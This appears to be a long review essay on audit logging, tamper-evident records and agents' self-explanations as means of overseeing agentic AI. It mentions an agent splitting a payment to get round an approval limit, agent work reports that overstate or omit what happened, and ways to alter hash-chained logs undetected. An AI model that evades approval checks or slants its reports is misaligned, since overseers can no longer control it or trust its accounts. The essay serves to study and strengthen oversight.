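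Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that if the records contain nothing about delegation, at least two ways of matching actions to delegations fit the same records. The proof comes close to restating its assumption. Their worked example also fails to illustrate the result, because dividing its six actions by trace produces the same groups as dividing them by tool.

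Mishra and Sharad propose that a gateway attach a delegation identifier to each action as it happens, which is still sound practical advice. A session number can't replace the identifier, because retries may spread one delegation over several sessions and sub-agents may start their own sessions. A plain number also can't show that one agent's authority came from another's.

### Trace formats and draft standards

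Companies can use existing standards for some of this. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open framework, standardises how software collects and exports traces, measurements and logs. W3C Trace Context defines identifiers that travel with a request from one service to the next. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) builds on both but lists information that the record of an ordinary call (a span) may lack, including the human's objective, the policy decision, the delegated authority and the sources in the model's context.

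OpenInference extends OpenTelemetry with conventions for AI applications, covering model calls, retrieved documents and tool use. According to Mishra and Sharad, OpenTelemetry can carry a delegation identifier but doesn't define who may issue one or how it passes to sub-agents. Two companies could add such a field and mean different things by it. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) still describes a common way of representing agents' events as something that would be useful to have.

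Sharif's draft is the most specific attempt here at a shared log format. Each record must contain the time, the agent and its version, the session, the type of action, the outcome, a trust level, a link to the previous record, and whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. The draft has little standing so far because it is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, by one author at the company CyberSecAI. The current version dates from 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027.

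Sharif presents the format as a way to comply with Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events. The draft gives August 2026 as the date this requirement takes effect, although by then the EU had postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that Article 12 doesn't require hash chains or other cryptographic protection.

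### Five conditions for a sound audit

Nian and colleagues define a log as adequate if an auditor can reach a defensible verdict from it. They write the verdict as

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

Here $s$ is the action, $c$ the context in which it happened, $\nu$ whether it complied with the policy, $r$ who or what was responsible, and $\sigma$ the protection of the record against changes. Each part requires one condition:

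| Condition | What the auditor must be able to establish | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did | The log has the refund but not the amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | What happened around the action | The log omits a blocked first attempt |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action followed the rule | The log has no place for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | The chain from the person to the tool | The log names only the last agent in the chain |
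| Evidence integrity | Whether someone changed the record | Any administrator can edit the log unnoticed |

The paper also gives ways to measure most of these. It measures recoverability by coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and fidelity, the average share of the necessary details that the log keeps for those actions. Suppose the log lists all five of a day's refunds, and an auditor needs the tool, time, amount, card and result of each. If the log stores only the tool and the time, coverage is 100% but fidelity is 40%, so a company that reported only coverage would seem to have an excellent log.

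A log's integrity can be rated on a scale from 0 to 3. At level 0, people can change entries undetected. Level 1 prevents them from deleting or reordering entries, level 2 links entries by hashes, and level 3 adds digital signatures that outsiders can check.

The framework is persuasive as a checklist, but nobody has shown that it works as a whole. Nian and colleagues have not audited a deployed system against all five conditions, and they offer no guidance on how high each score should be. Their evidence comes from their own tools, including a scanner that reported 617 security problems in six open-source agent projects. Those problems are a reason to doubt the projects' logs, but the scanner did not measure the logs themselves.

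### One missing field

The paper's most useful result concerns rules that software can check mechanically. Let $F_\pi$ be the set of fields needed to check a rule $\pi$ against a log $\mathcal{L}$. If even one of those fields is missing from every relevant record, then

$$\pi(\mathcal{L}) = \bot$$

The symbol $\bot$ means that the log doesn't contain enough information to decide between "complied" and "violated". The proof takes a few lines, since a decision needs every field in the set and one of them is missing. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the result isn't deep, but it is a problem for anyone who judges a log by its size, because recording more events doesn't help if none of them contains the missing field.

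Take the rule that refunds above £200 need prior approval. The support agent's log for order 5518 contains two entries:

| Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:38 | Look up order 5518 | Customer paid £340 |
| 10:43 | Refund £340 | Accepted |

The refund is above the limit, so the agent needed approval. Osei may have given it by phone at 10:41, or nobody may have given it. The log entries would be the same either way, so neither the auditor nor the company can use them to prove whether the agent broke the rule. Logging more lookups and refunds in the same format wouldn't settle the question.

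Now the company adds an approval field, which the gateway fills in before it releases the payment. The auditor's answer depends on what the field contains:

| Approval field for the £340 refund | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Osei approved £340 at 10:41 | Complied |
| No approval given | Violated |
| Osei approved £340 at 10:50 | Violated: the approval came after the refund |
| Osei approved £240 at 10:41 | Violated: the approval covered a smaller sum |
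| Blank | Undecidable |

If the gateway leaves the approval field blank both when nobody approved the action and when the approval system was down, the auditor cannot tell which happened. The gateway has to write "no approval" explicitly. Mishra and Sharad describe the same problem with delegation identifiers, where a missing one could mean either that nobody delegated the action or that the record is incomplete.

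The formal result is slightly too strong for a rule like this. If the refund had been £150, the amount alone would show that the agent complied, because the rule doesn't apply to that amount. But the case would still be undecidable under the definition if the approval field were missing. Making the required fields depend on the amount would fix this without changing the answer for £340.

A log could follow the format in Sharif's draft perfectly and still fail, because the mandatory fields don't include an approver and record a tool call's arguments only as a hash. From those fields alone, an auditor couldn't tell that the refund was above £200, let alone that Osei had approved it. A company should therefore work out which fields its rules require, instead of adopting a format and hoping it covers them.

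The result applies only to what Nian and colleagues call structural policies, which software can check against recorded facts. The policy "Do not disclose information that could identify the customer" is not structural. A log can preserve the message the agent sent, but someone still has to judge whether a reader could identify the customer from it.

### Hash chains and signatures

An auditor who finds Osei's approval in the log also needs to know that nobody added it later. The usual protection starts with a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into a string of 64 characters, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

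In a hash chain, each record contains the hash of the one before it:

$$p_n = H(r_{n-1})$$

Here $r_{n-1}$ is the whole previous record, including the hash stored in it, and $p_n$ is the hash that record $n$ stores. For the refund, with invented and shortened hashes, the chain could look like this:

| Record | Content | Stored hash of previous record | Hash of this record, when calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
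| 1 | 10:38, look up order 5518, paid £340 | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:41, Osei approves refund of £340 | 7c1e | b09a |
| 3 | 10:43, refund £340, accepted | b09a | 42d7 |

Suppose Osei approved only £240, and someone later changes the amount in record 2 to £340. The hash of record 2 changes, say from b09a to e5f3, but record 3 still contains b09a. Anyone who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch.

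Hash functions are public, however, so a more careful culprit can also put e5f3 into record 3, which makes the chain consistent again. A digital signature makes this harder. The recorder signs each record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the private key, the culprit can't sign the altered records. Signatures protect the company against an outsider or a dishonest clerk, but they don't protect an auditor against the company, which holds the key.

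Someone can also delete record 3. Records 1 and 2 still match and their signatures are still valid, so the log now ends with an approved refund that appears never to have taken place. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a test of this. Its checks caught forged signatures and changes to an entry's agent, model, time, tool or arguments, but they missed the deletion of entries from the end because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

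Bindschaedler and colleagues found the same weakness when they tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. On its own, the hash chain detected edits and deletions at nine positions but missed both at the last event.

The remedy is to keep the latest hash somewhere the culprit can't alter it. If the company sends 42d7 to its auditor at 10:44, it can't later change or remove any of the three records without causing a mismatch.

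| Change to the log | Hash chain alone | With signatures | With the latest hash held elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit record 2 | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Edit record 2 and repair record 3 | Missed | Detected, unless the culprit has the key | Detected |
| Edit record 3 | Missed | Detected, unless the culprit has the key | Detected |
| Delete record 3 | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Never record an action | Missed | Missed | Missed |

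An outside copy also exposes a company that shows two parties different versions of its log. Each version may be internally consistent, but only one can match the hash the company handed over at the time. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish a combined hash for each batch of events on a public blockchain, so two organisations in a dispute don't need to have agreed beforehand on whom to trust with it. Within a single company, they consider it sufficient to keep a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite.

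Sharif's draft ends each session with a closing record that contains a hash of the whole session, and recommends keeping that hash in a separate system. A log without a closing record should arouse suspicion. But the draft also has monitoring software add a substitute record when an agent crashes, so a log that someone cut short could pass for one from a crashed agent.

Nian and colleagues put AEGIS at the top of their integrity scale, but in the code printed by Yuan and colleagues, the hash covers only the record's identifier, the agent, the tool call, the time and the previous hash. It doesn't cover the decision to allow or block the call, or a reviewer's approval. If the working system does the same, the field that decides the refund rule is one of the few without protection, and someone could change "block" to "allow" in an old record without breaking the chain or the signature.

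Unrecorded events are the hardest problem. If the agent can reach the payment provider without going through the gateway, it can issue a refund that never enters the log, and every hash will still match. Yuan and colleagues say that their system doesn't defend against calls that bypass it. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals. They also warn that once an attacker controls the machine that writes the log, new entries may be false from the start.

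A company can reduce the risk by giving the payment provider's password to the gateway instead of the agent. It can also compare the log with the provider's own list of refunds. *Mandato* (2026) proposes a similar test: engineers restart the gateway and interrupt its rule checks, then count how many of the calls that reached the tools have a matching log record. The target is 100%, and the paper counts any gap as a defect. It reports no results from the test.

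### What logging costs

Nian and colleagues answer the objection that all this would slow an agent too much by citing AEGIS, which added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each tool call. Yuan and colleagues measured this delay over 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation. It was at least 14.7 milliseconds for the slowest 5% of calls and at least 23.1 for the slowest 1%. At the median delay, a run with 200 tool calls would take less than two seconds longer, while a single call to the model usually takes between one and thirty seconds.

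The measurement covers extracting the arguments, a round trip to the gateway, classifying the call and checking the rules. Yuan and colleagues don't list signing or storing the record among the timed steps, so 8.3 milliseconds is mainly the time taken to check a call before it runs. A gateway in another data centre would add network delay. The paper's plot of the same test gives a median of 8.1 milliseconds instead, but the difference doesn't matter here.

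Other teams have timed operations closer to the log itself. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gateway built into an operating system and reports a time for the hash chain alone.

| Source | What the team timed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Checking one tool call at a local gateway | 8.3 milliseconds (median) |
| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | All security checks on a request with one tool call | About 0.17 milliseconds (average) |
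| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Recording one event with full protection | About 0.05 milliseconds (median) |
| *Governed MCP* | Adding one record to a hash chain | 0.0007 milliseconds |

The table shows that hashing and signing take very little time compared with a model call. Even the figure from Bindschaedler and colleagues overstates the time that protection adds, because writing a plain log entry took 0.02 milliseconds in the same test. The teams used different machines and timed different things, so their results can't be used to rank the systems.

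Protecting the end of the log takes more time or money. *Governed MCP* estimates that saving the latest hash to permanent storage after every decision would take about one millisecond, over a thousand times as long as calculating the hash, and its design omits that step. Bindschaedler and colleagues save the outside copy for every hundredth event, so at one event per second an attacker would have up to 100 seconds to alter the newest records. At assumed prices, they project a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap blockchain network.

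These figures exclude the time people spend waiting for an approval or reading the log afterwards. For many companies, that time will matter far more than milliseconds.

### What the agent did, but not why

Many "why" questions are really about an earlier event, and a good log contains earlier events. This gives defenders of the log view an underrated reply to the objection that even a complete log of the refund doesn't show why the agent made it.

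*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested this with simulated workflows that had to update a ticket, a document or an order. In 216 faulty runs, one component picked a valid reference to the wrong item. The later steps all worked properly, so the workflow updated the wrong item and failed its final check. Five language models then read the records and tried to find the step where the error began. With the full record, they found it in 34% to 97% of cases, depending on the model.

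Zhu and Pu also tested the models with only generic fields that fit OpenTelemetry and OpenInference. The models still detected almost every failure, but they found its origin in at most 0.5% of cases. When Zhu and Pu kept everything in the record except the reference that the component had selected and that reference's type, no model ever found the origin.

The test's design partly guaranteed that last result. The faulty runs came in pairs that differed only in where the error began, and removing the selected reference made the two records identical. Real errors may leave other clues, and a company can add fields to either format. But the missing information was what a component had selected, which software can record. If the support agent refunded the wrong order because a lookup returned the wrong order number, a log containing that number is enough to explain the mistake without any account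 from the model.

This kind of explanation is not enough when the question is why the agent made a particular choice. Suppose the customer asked for a replacement coffee machine and the agent sent a refund instead. The log contains the message, the refund policy and the tools for both options. The model may have misread the message or followed a line in the policy that favours refunds, and the log is consistent with both.

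People who favour logs disagree about whether to record the model's reasoning. The Singapore guidance favours logging it. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave raw reasoning out because it varies between models, raises privacy concerns, and the provider's contract may forbid storing it. Sharif's draft allows a hash of the reasoning, which could confirm that a text presented later is the one the model wrote at the time, but nobody could recover the reasoning from the hash. Anyone who wants to know why the customer got money instead of a coffee machine has to read what the model wrote and decide how far to believe it.

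## The view that the agent should give its own reasons

Suppose that, just before refunding the £340, the support agent had written a short note saying that the coffee machine was out of stock for three weeks and that the policy was to prefer a refund when a replacement would take longer than ten days. The note would explain why the agent issued the refund. The log may well contain the stock lookup and the policy page, but no field marks them as the reasons for the refund.

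People who want the agent to explain itself argue that its text is the only part of the record that contains a reason, so an explanation that leaves it out is someone else's guess. The argument is strongest for options the agent considered and rejected. If the agent considered offering a repair and decided against it, it made no tool call for the repair, so the harness had no action to record.

They also argue that people will read the agent's account. A run with 200 tool calls produces far more output than a busy reviewer will read, while a work report usually fits on a screen. Google (2025) made this argument when it launched Antigravity, a tool for directing coding agents. Under the heading "Verify with Artifacts, not logs", it said that scrolling through raw tool calls is tedious, so its agents produce task lists, plans, screenshots and browser recordings instead. Not all of these support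 the view that the agent should give its own reasons. A plan is the model's own account, but a browser recording shows what appeared on the screen and is closer to a log.

### Who relies on agents' accounts

Relying on what agents write is more a common practice than a position people defend. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. One developer compared the reasoning before each step with the work that followed, then skimmed the closing summary. Another read only the plan and the result and didn't care what the agent did in between. A third asked the agent to draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe such habits as necessary adaptations to the amount of material but don't claim they are safe.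 Developers who read the plan instead of the work, for instance, assume that the agent followed the plan.

Other users are more suspicious. Yan, Lei and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of coding agents for *From Watching to Steering* (2026). These users questioned summaries without verifiable evidence and preferred accounts based on observable actions. Both groups were small and experienced, so neither shows what most people do.

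*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), is the best defence of self-explanations. They call a model's explanation faithful if reading it helps people or other models predict the model's answers to similar questions. In one test, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. A second model then predicted the first model's verdict on a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The explanations improved predictions for all 18 models tested, although some explanations misled every predictor. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations also helped human predictors.

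This standard is modest but practical. If the agent says it issued a refund because the machine was out of stock, the support manager can expect it to send a replacement when the machine is back in stock, and can check whether it does. However, both teams tested answers to single questions, and an explanation of a run with dozens of tool calls has many more chances to be wrong.

### Four kinds of account

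| Account | When it appears | What its writer has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Visible reasoning | Before a tool call | The instructions and the results so far |
| Provider's summary | Alongside the hidden reasoning | The hidden reasoning |
| Work report | After the last tool call | The conversation, including the results |
| Answer to a later question | Whenever someone asks | The conversation, or only the log |

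Visible reasoning is the explanation most likely to describe why the agent acted, because it can affect the action. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. When the model writes its reasoning before a tool call, that reasoning becomes part of the input from which it generates the call.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports a test of this with two small open models acting as agents that handled log files. The researchers prepared pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, let the model write its reasoning for each, and then swapped the two texts. The model's next command depended mainly on the swapped reasoning, even when that reasoning contradicted the history. The history still had some influence, and larger models may behave differently, but the result is a good reason to prefer text written before an action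 to text written after it.

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the provider uses a different model to summarise the agent's reasoning, and the agent never receives the summary. The summary therefore can't have influenced the refund. If it mentions the stock level but not the repair, a reader can't tell whether the agent never considered a repair or the summarising model left it out.

The agent writes its work report after it knows how the run turned out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) point out in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* that this leaves developers reviewing a summary the agent wrote about itself, not a display someone designed. The company's instructions also shape the report. For example, OpenAI's *Prompt guidance* includes an instruction to flag any assumptions or decisions to the user. If a report mentions no assumptions, the agent may have made none, or nobody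 may have asked it to list them.

### Asking the agent afterwards

The value of a later answer depends on which model gives it and what is in its context. Suppose a supervisor asks the next morning why the customer got a refund instead of a replacement. If she asks in the same session, the harness sends the model the earlier conversation with her question at the end. Recent Claude models also receive their reasoning from earlier turns by default, so the model can use what it wrote before the refund.

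Older Claude models lose their earlier reasoning once the user sends a new message. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, written for the GPT-5.5 generation, shows a conversation in which inputs and outputs carry over but reasoning does not. A model without its earlier reasoning has to infer its reasons from its actions, much as the supervisor would. Even a model that still has its reasoning writes a new text in reply, and a question such as "Why did you ignore the customer?" may lead it to apologise instead of explain.

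Long sessions cause another problem. When a conversation no longer fits into the model's input, the harness may replace the older part with a summary, which engineers call compaction. In *GPT‑6 Astra*, OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can lose details such as why a fix failed. OpenAI has introduced an experimental alternative for its coding agent Codex, in which the model keeps notes and can search the earlier conversation. That should make it more useful to question the agent later, if the feature is switched on.

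If the session is gone, the supervisor can give the log to a fresh model. Even if this model has the same name and version as the one that issued the refund, it has no memory of the run, so it can only interpret the log as an outsider would. Its interpretation can still save her hours of reading.

Some evidence supports having the same model explain the action. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that models predict their own behaviour better than other models do. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped predictors more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. But *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes mixed to negative findings on whether self-explanations reflect the real mechanism, and notes that researchers are still trying to separate self-knowledge from ordinary inference.

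Knowing an agent's tendency is also different from knowing what happened in one run. A fresh copy of the agent might correctly predict that it would refund an out-of-stock item, but it would have no evidence beyond the log that the stock level determined the agent's action at 10:43.

### What customers can see and keep

Customers now have less access to models' reasoning than they used to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning and the Claude 4 models returned a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Claude 5 and later models return a summary only if the customer asks for one, as do OpenAI's hosted reasoning models. A company that runs a gpt-oss model itself can store the full reasoning, but OpenAI tells developers to remove old reasoning from the conversation after the final answer, so the company has to save a copy first.

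Like Anthropic, OpenAI can return the hidden reasoning in encrypted form, which customers can keep but not read. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening a coding agent's saved session to inspect its reasoning and finding a 600-character signature but no text.

The encrypted copy isn't much use to an outside auditor either, because for several of Anthropic's newest models it works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. Switching models can also make it useless. If a company moves a session from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5, anyone who then asks about an earlier action is questioning a model that didn't take the action and can't read the reasoning of the model that did.

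Anthropic offers a partial substitute. Some Claude models write short updates between tool calls, telling the person watching what they have just found and what they will do next. A beta setting returns a summary of these updates while keeping the reasoning hidden. A company could store the updates with the tool calls, but the model may skip any of them, and it writes fewer in long chains of tool calls, where an investigator would probably need them most.

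Companies may not be able to get around this by telling the agent to write out its reasoning in the reply. Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse requests that try to extract their internal reasoning. This matters to a firm that follows FINOS's Tier 2, which calls for logging the agent's reasoning before each tool call. An agent is probably less likely to refuse if asked for a one-line purpose instead of its whole train of thought, but the shorter answer reveals less about its reasoning.

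### Tying each claim to evidence

Supporters of self-explanation have a good reply to doubts about accuracy: the reader shouldn't have to believe the agent. Each claim in its report should point to the tool result that supports it, so the reader can check the important claims without reading the whole log.

*Introducing Codex* (2025), OpenAI's launch announcement, includes a system message that requires the agent to add citations to its final response where relevant. Claims about code changes should cite the file and line numbers, and claims about tests should cite the relevant lines of terminal output. The agent may not cite blank lines or earlier descriptions of changes. OpenAI still considered it essential for users to review all the code themselves.

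*TRACER* (2026) describes a stricter format for agents that answer questions using tools. Each sentence comes with a record of the tool result it relies on, the exact passage, and whether the sentence quotes, condenses or draws an inference from that passage. The inference label is especially useful because it shows the reader that the evidence doesn't contain the claim itself.

The following work report combines three cases from Yang and colleagues' study to show what links can reveal. In it, the agent says that a plugin for a coding tool now starts normally, the code is clean, and the fix is live.

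| Claim | Linked record | What the record supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plugin starts normally | A start-up test with a mock client finished in 19 milliseconds | The plugin starts with a stand-in for the real tool | Whether it starts in the real tool |
| The code is clean | "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." | The code checker ran | Whether it found errors, since the agent had filtered its output |
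| The fix is live | A successful health result for an older version | The older version works | Whether the new version is running |

All three claims went beyond the evidence. The user's next attempt to start the plugin hung, a later check found a formatting error, and production was still running the old version. None of the linked records was false, and a reader who saw only green ticks might have accepted all three claims. The links help because they let a reader see the mock client, the filtered line and the old version number next to the claims.

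Yang and colleagues recommend that a report include the version it concerns, the conditions of each check, the supporting record and anything still unverified. The agent could have written that the plugin started up with a mock client but that nobody had yet tried it in the real tool. That would still describe the agent's progress and show the user what to do next. The researchers haven't tested whether such reports lead people to better decisions.

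Software can confirm that a cited line exists, but someone still has to judge whether it supports the claim. This gets harder in long runs. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes that an agent may paraphrase evidence, compress it into memory or pass it to another agent before it appears in a claim, and that reliably tracing a claim back through those steps remains an open problem.

Links also don't reveal what a report leaves out. The agent that split a £14,000 payment to avoid a second approval could report that it had paid the supplier in two instalments and link each one to a genuine bank confirmation. Every claim would be accurate, but the reader wouldn't learn about the blocked request.

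### What a link cannot establish about motive

The agent said that it refunded the £340 because the coffee machine was out of stock. A link to the stock lookup lets readers check this reason, which would be false if the lookup showed 40 machines in the warehouse or took place after the refund.

If the lookup did show an empty warehouse, the link confirms that the stated fact was true and that the model had received it before acting, but not that the fact led to the refund. The agent might have issued a refund anyway, perhaps because the policy page mentioned refunds first. Yang and colleagues found a similar gap in technical explanations, where an agent blamed one audio component for a silent player although its observations didn't show that component was the cause.

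Linking the claim to the model's earlier reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. It shows that the agent's account stayed the same, but the earlier reasoning is also text from the same model. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers could predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. When they altered that activity to push the model towards a wrong answer, it sometimes made up facts to support the answer. This is compatible with the log-file experiment, because written reasoning can influence an action even if something earlier in the computation influenced the reasoning.

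To find out whether the stock level mattered, someone would have to run the agent again with the coffee machine in stock. The agent's explanation is still useful for choosing which input to change first.

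## The view that a short decision record and a responsible person are enough

People who hold the third view want companies to keep a two-line decision record of what an agent did and discard most of the transcript. The record would give who decided, on what grounds and under which rule. If a clerk had refunded a customer £340 instead of providing a coffee machine, a manager would have asked for the same information, and nobody would have tried to reconstruct the clerk's thoughts. Few companies would run an agent again to find out why it issued that refund.

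This view appeals largely because it avoids the question of what happened inside the model. If the stock level and the policy justified the refund, the refund was acceptable whatever led the model to issue it. The customer or an auditor can check the stock level and the policy, and they know whom to ask if either is wrong.

### What goes into a decision record

Software teams kept such records long before they had agents. Barba (2026), in *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI*, recommends a format that dates from 2011 and has four parts. For the change that raised a retry limit from three to seven, which an engineer found months later without any explanation, the entry might have looked like this:

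| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Context | The warehouse's stock service drops up to five requests in a row during its nightly restart |
| Decision | Raise the retry limit from three to seven |
| Alternatives considered | Move our nightly job (it would miss the morning deliveries); wait longer between retries (too slow for customers) |
| Consequences | We notice a real outage later. Lower the limit again when the warehouse replaces the service |

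The engineer now knows to leave the limit alone until the warehouse replaces its service. The rejected alternatives are especially valuable because they can't be seen in the code or the tests. The four parts don't include a name or a rule, so a company that wants to assign responsibility has to add both.

Agents make these entries easy to write. In Barba's workflow, a person states the choice and the reason in one line, the agent drafts the entry, and the person corrects it and takes responsibility for it. Later agent sessions also read the entry, which keeps them from reopening settled questions. Barba admits that a careless person could accept the draft without understanding it, and doesn't claim that any record prevents this.

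### The case against keeping the transcript

Barba thinks the transcript of a long exploratory session "is not the artifact worth keeping", because much of it may be false starts that a human programmer would never have written down.

Zhang and Sun (2026) add in *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* that transcripts can contain stale conclusions, which are worse than dead ends because they can mislead. An agent may write at step 40 that a database driver is causing a fault and discover at step 90 that it isn't. Someone who searches the transcript for "driver" and stops at the first match gets the wrong answer.

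Transcripts can also contain passwords, copied documents and details of private systems. A second agent that reads one may come across instructions that an attacker planted in a web page the first agent visited. Having to read dozens of exchanges before looking at the code adds to a reviewer's work.

Zhang and Sun propose giving reviewers a short package of claims that a person has confirmed, with links to the underlying material for any claim that needs inspection. They have tried this only in a small simulation with seven past pull requests, and they don't claim that it reduces reviewers' work.

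A transcript also records the employee who gave the instructions. It shows when they worked, how often they had to correct the agent and which basic questions they asked. A manager who gets access to investigate a fault can later use the same files to compare staff.

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 professionals who build, manage or use algorithmic systems about the effects of record-keeping for those systems. Of the 100, 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those 58 considered the changes positive. Twenty-two said employees had changed their behaviour, often by taking more care. But 23 had seen employees resist or evade the record-keeping, and one described people altering information in bulk to meet their targets and changing it back after the audit.

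Chappidi and colleagues use the term "accountability capture" for the way organisations rearrange work to make it recordable, and for the effects of doing so. With agents, a developer who knows that managers read the sessions might first try out ideas in a private chatbot and give the company's agent only the tidy version.

The survey supports caution about records in general more than it supports keeping them short. It covered many kinds of algorithmic systems, most respondents had no more than five years' experience, and it didn't compare full transcripts with brief notes. A brief note exposes less about the employee, but it is easier to slant because whoever writes it chooses every word.

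### An owner named in advance

A company can't predict everything an agent will do, but it can decide in advance who will answer for it. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* prohibits AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, with which contributors certify that they may submit the code. The human submitter must add it, review all the generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. If the patch later breaks something, the maintainers know whom to contact without first working out who or what wrote each line.

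Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes this kind of responsibility from provenance, the history of who or what contributed to a piece of work. When Jarmak takes over another contributor's fix, the new pull request keeps the original author's name on the work, but Jarmak is responsible for the decision to submit it. By the same logic, a person can be fully responsible for a change even if an agent wrote every line of it.

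Kernel developers also tried to record provenance, with less success. In an earlier version of the Linux kernel documentation, they asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the AI tool and model version. In July 2026, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", because model names gave companies free advertising and were of little use to reviewers. One developer suggested listing what the model had helped with, such as design or tests. At least one maintainer was deleting the tags before accepting patches.

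Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, defended the tag that month in the thread *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*. He wanted to know when someone had used a model so that he could review the patch accordingly. A participant in another thread, *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, replied in effect that the tag was missing where reviewers most needed it, because inexperienced developers who simply trust the model's output tend to leave it out, from shame or because they want full credit.

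The figures support that objection. In one development cycle, 1,884 of 18,533 changes (about 10%) carried the tag, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains*. One maintainer guessed that around 90% of contributors now use language models. On 8 October 2026, the kernel's senior developers agreed to drop the tag. By then Kroah-Hartman also supported removing it, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*. The request for the tag is no longer in the current documentation, but the rule about human responsibility is still there.

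Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, argued that a disclosure rule is useful even if some people ignore it, because everyone else then knows what the project expects. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replied that he expects contributors to understand what they submit, whichever tools they use.

Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but the suggested place to explain this is now the cover letter, an email that introduces a set of patches, rather than the permanent description of each change. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that people will not easily be able to tell whether AI-written code introduced a defect. This is a loss, but probably a small one, because so few contributors used the tag that the untagged changes must have included a great deal of AI-assisted work. Anyone comparing defect rates between tagged and untagged changes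 would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

### Saved sessions or thin tags

Other projects face the same choice between a saved session, which holds almost everything, and a tag of a few words. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *What Will Replace Pull Requests*, reviewed 50 documents from 31 companies, projects and individuals, published between October 2025 and October 2026, to find out what people propose to use instead of pull requests or alongside them. They distinguish five roles that a pull request combines, and count how many documents assign each role to a given mechanism. Three of their six mechanisms are the most relevant here:

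| Role of a pull request | Conversation with the agent | Saved session | Restricting who may contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration: groups changes to test and merge together | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Review: lets others inspect and discuss the change | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Rationale: records why someone made, accepted or rejected it | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Accountability: records who proposed and who approved it | 1 | 2 | 10 |
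| External contribution: lets outsiders propose changes | 0 | 0 | 13 |

The last column includes documents that limit a role as well as those that support it. Few documents rely on a saved session to settle who is accountable. Projects concerned about accountability mostly control who may contribute, which fits the third view's emphasis on a responsible person.

The company Entire sells the fullest kind of record. For each change an agent makes, its product saves the transcript, prompts, tool calls and a list of the files involved, next to the code. Zed, which makes a code editor, has built Delta, a tool in which developers review changes inside the conversation with the agent. By mid-September, 33 people had made 570 changes to Delta's own code this way. At the other extreme, the compiler project LLVM asks for the same short tag that the kernel developers have just dropped. Treude and Baltes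 still describe the kernel's tag as current because they ran their last search two days before the kernel developers' meeting.

Twenty-two documents described lost provenance as a problem, meaning that nobody preserves the prompts, actions and decisions behind generated code. Most of these came from vendors, including every document from Zed and Entire, whose products store sessions. The nine documents by maintainers focused instead on what a project may expect of contributors, which all nine discussed, and on who is responsible for a change, which seven discussed.

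Vendors have an interest in presenting lost provenance as a problem, which is a good reason for suspicion, but the problem may still be real. Maintainers who wrote policies while flooded with contributions were dealing with the reviews in front of them, and missing provenance tends to hurt whoever investigates a fault a year later. None of the 22 documents tested whether session records help reviewers find defects. Treude and Baltes plan to test this in an experiment.

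The counts cover only the documents the search found, so they don't measure what software projects generally do. The search started from links in a single news article and used one search engine, and 22 of the 50 documents came from vendors. Two language models did the main classification, and one author resolved the cases where they differed, without a second human coder.

### An approval that covers one exact payment

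Short records suit payment approvals best, because a few fields can contain nearly everything that matters. *Distance from the Truth* (2026), a paper on the risks of handling payments for merchants, proposes that an approval should cover only the exact instructions, the versions of the policy and of the approver's authority, and a limited period. The payment system would check these details again immediately before making the payment.

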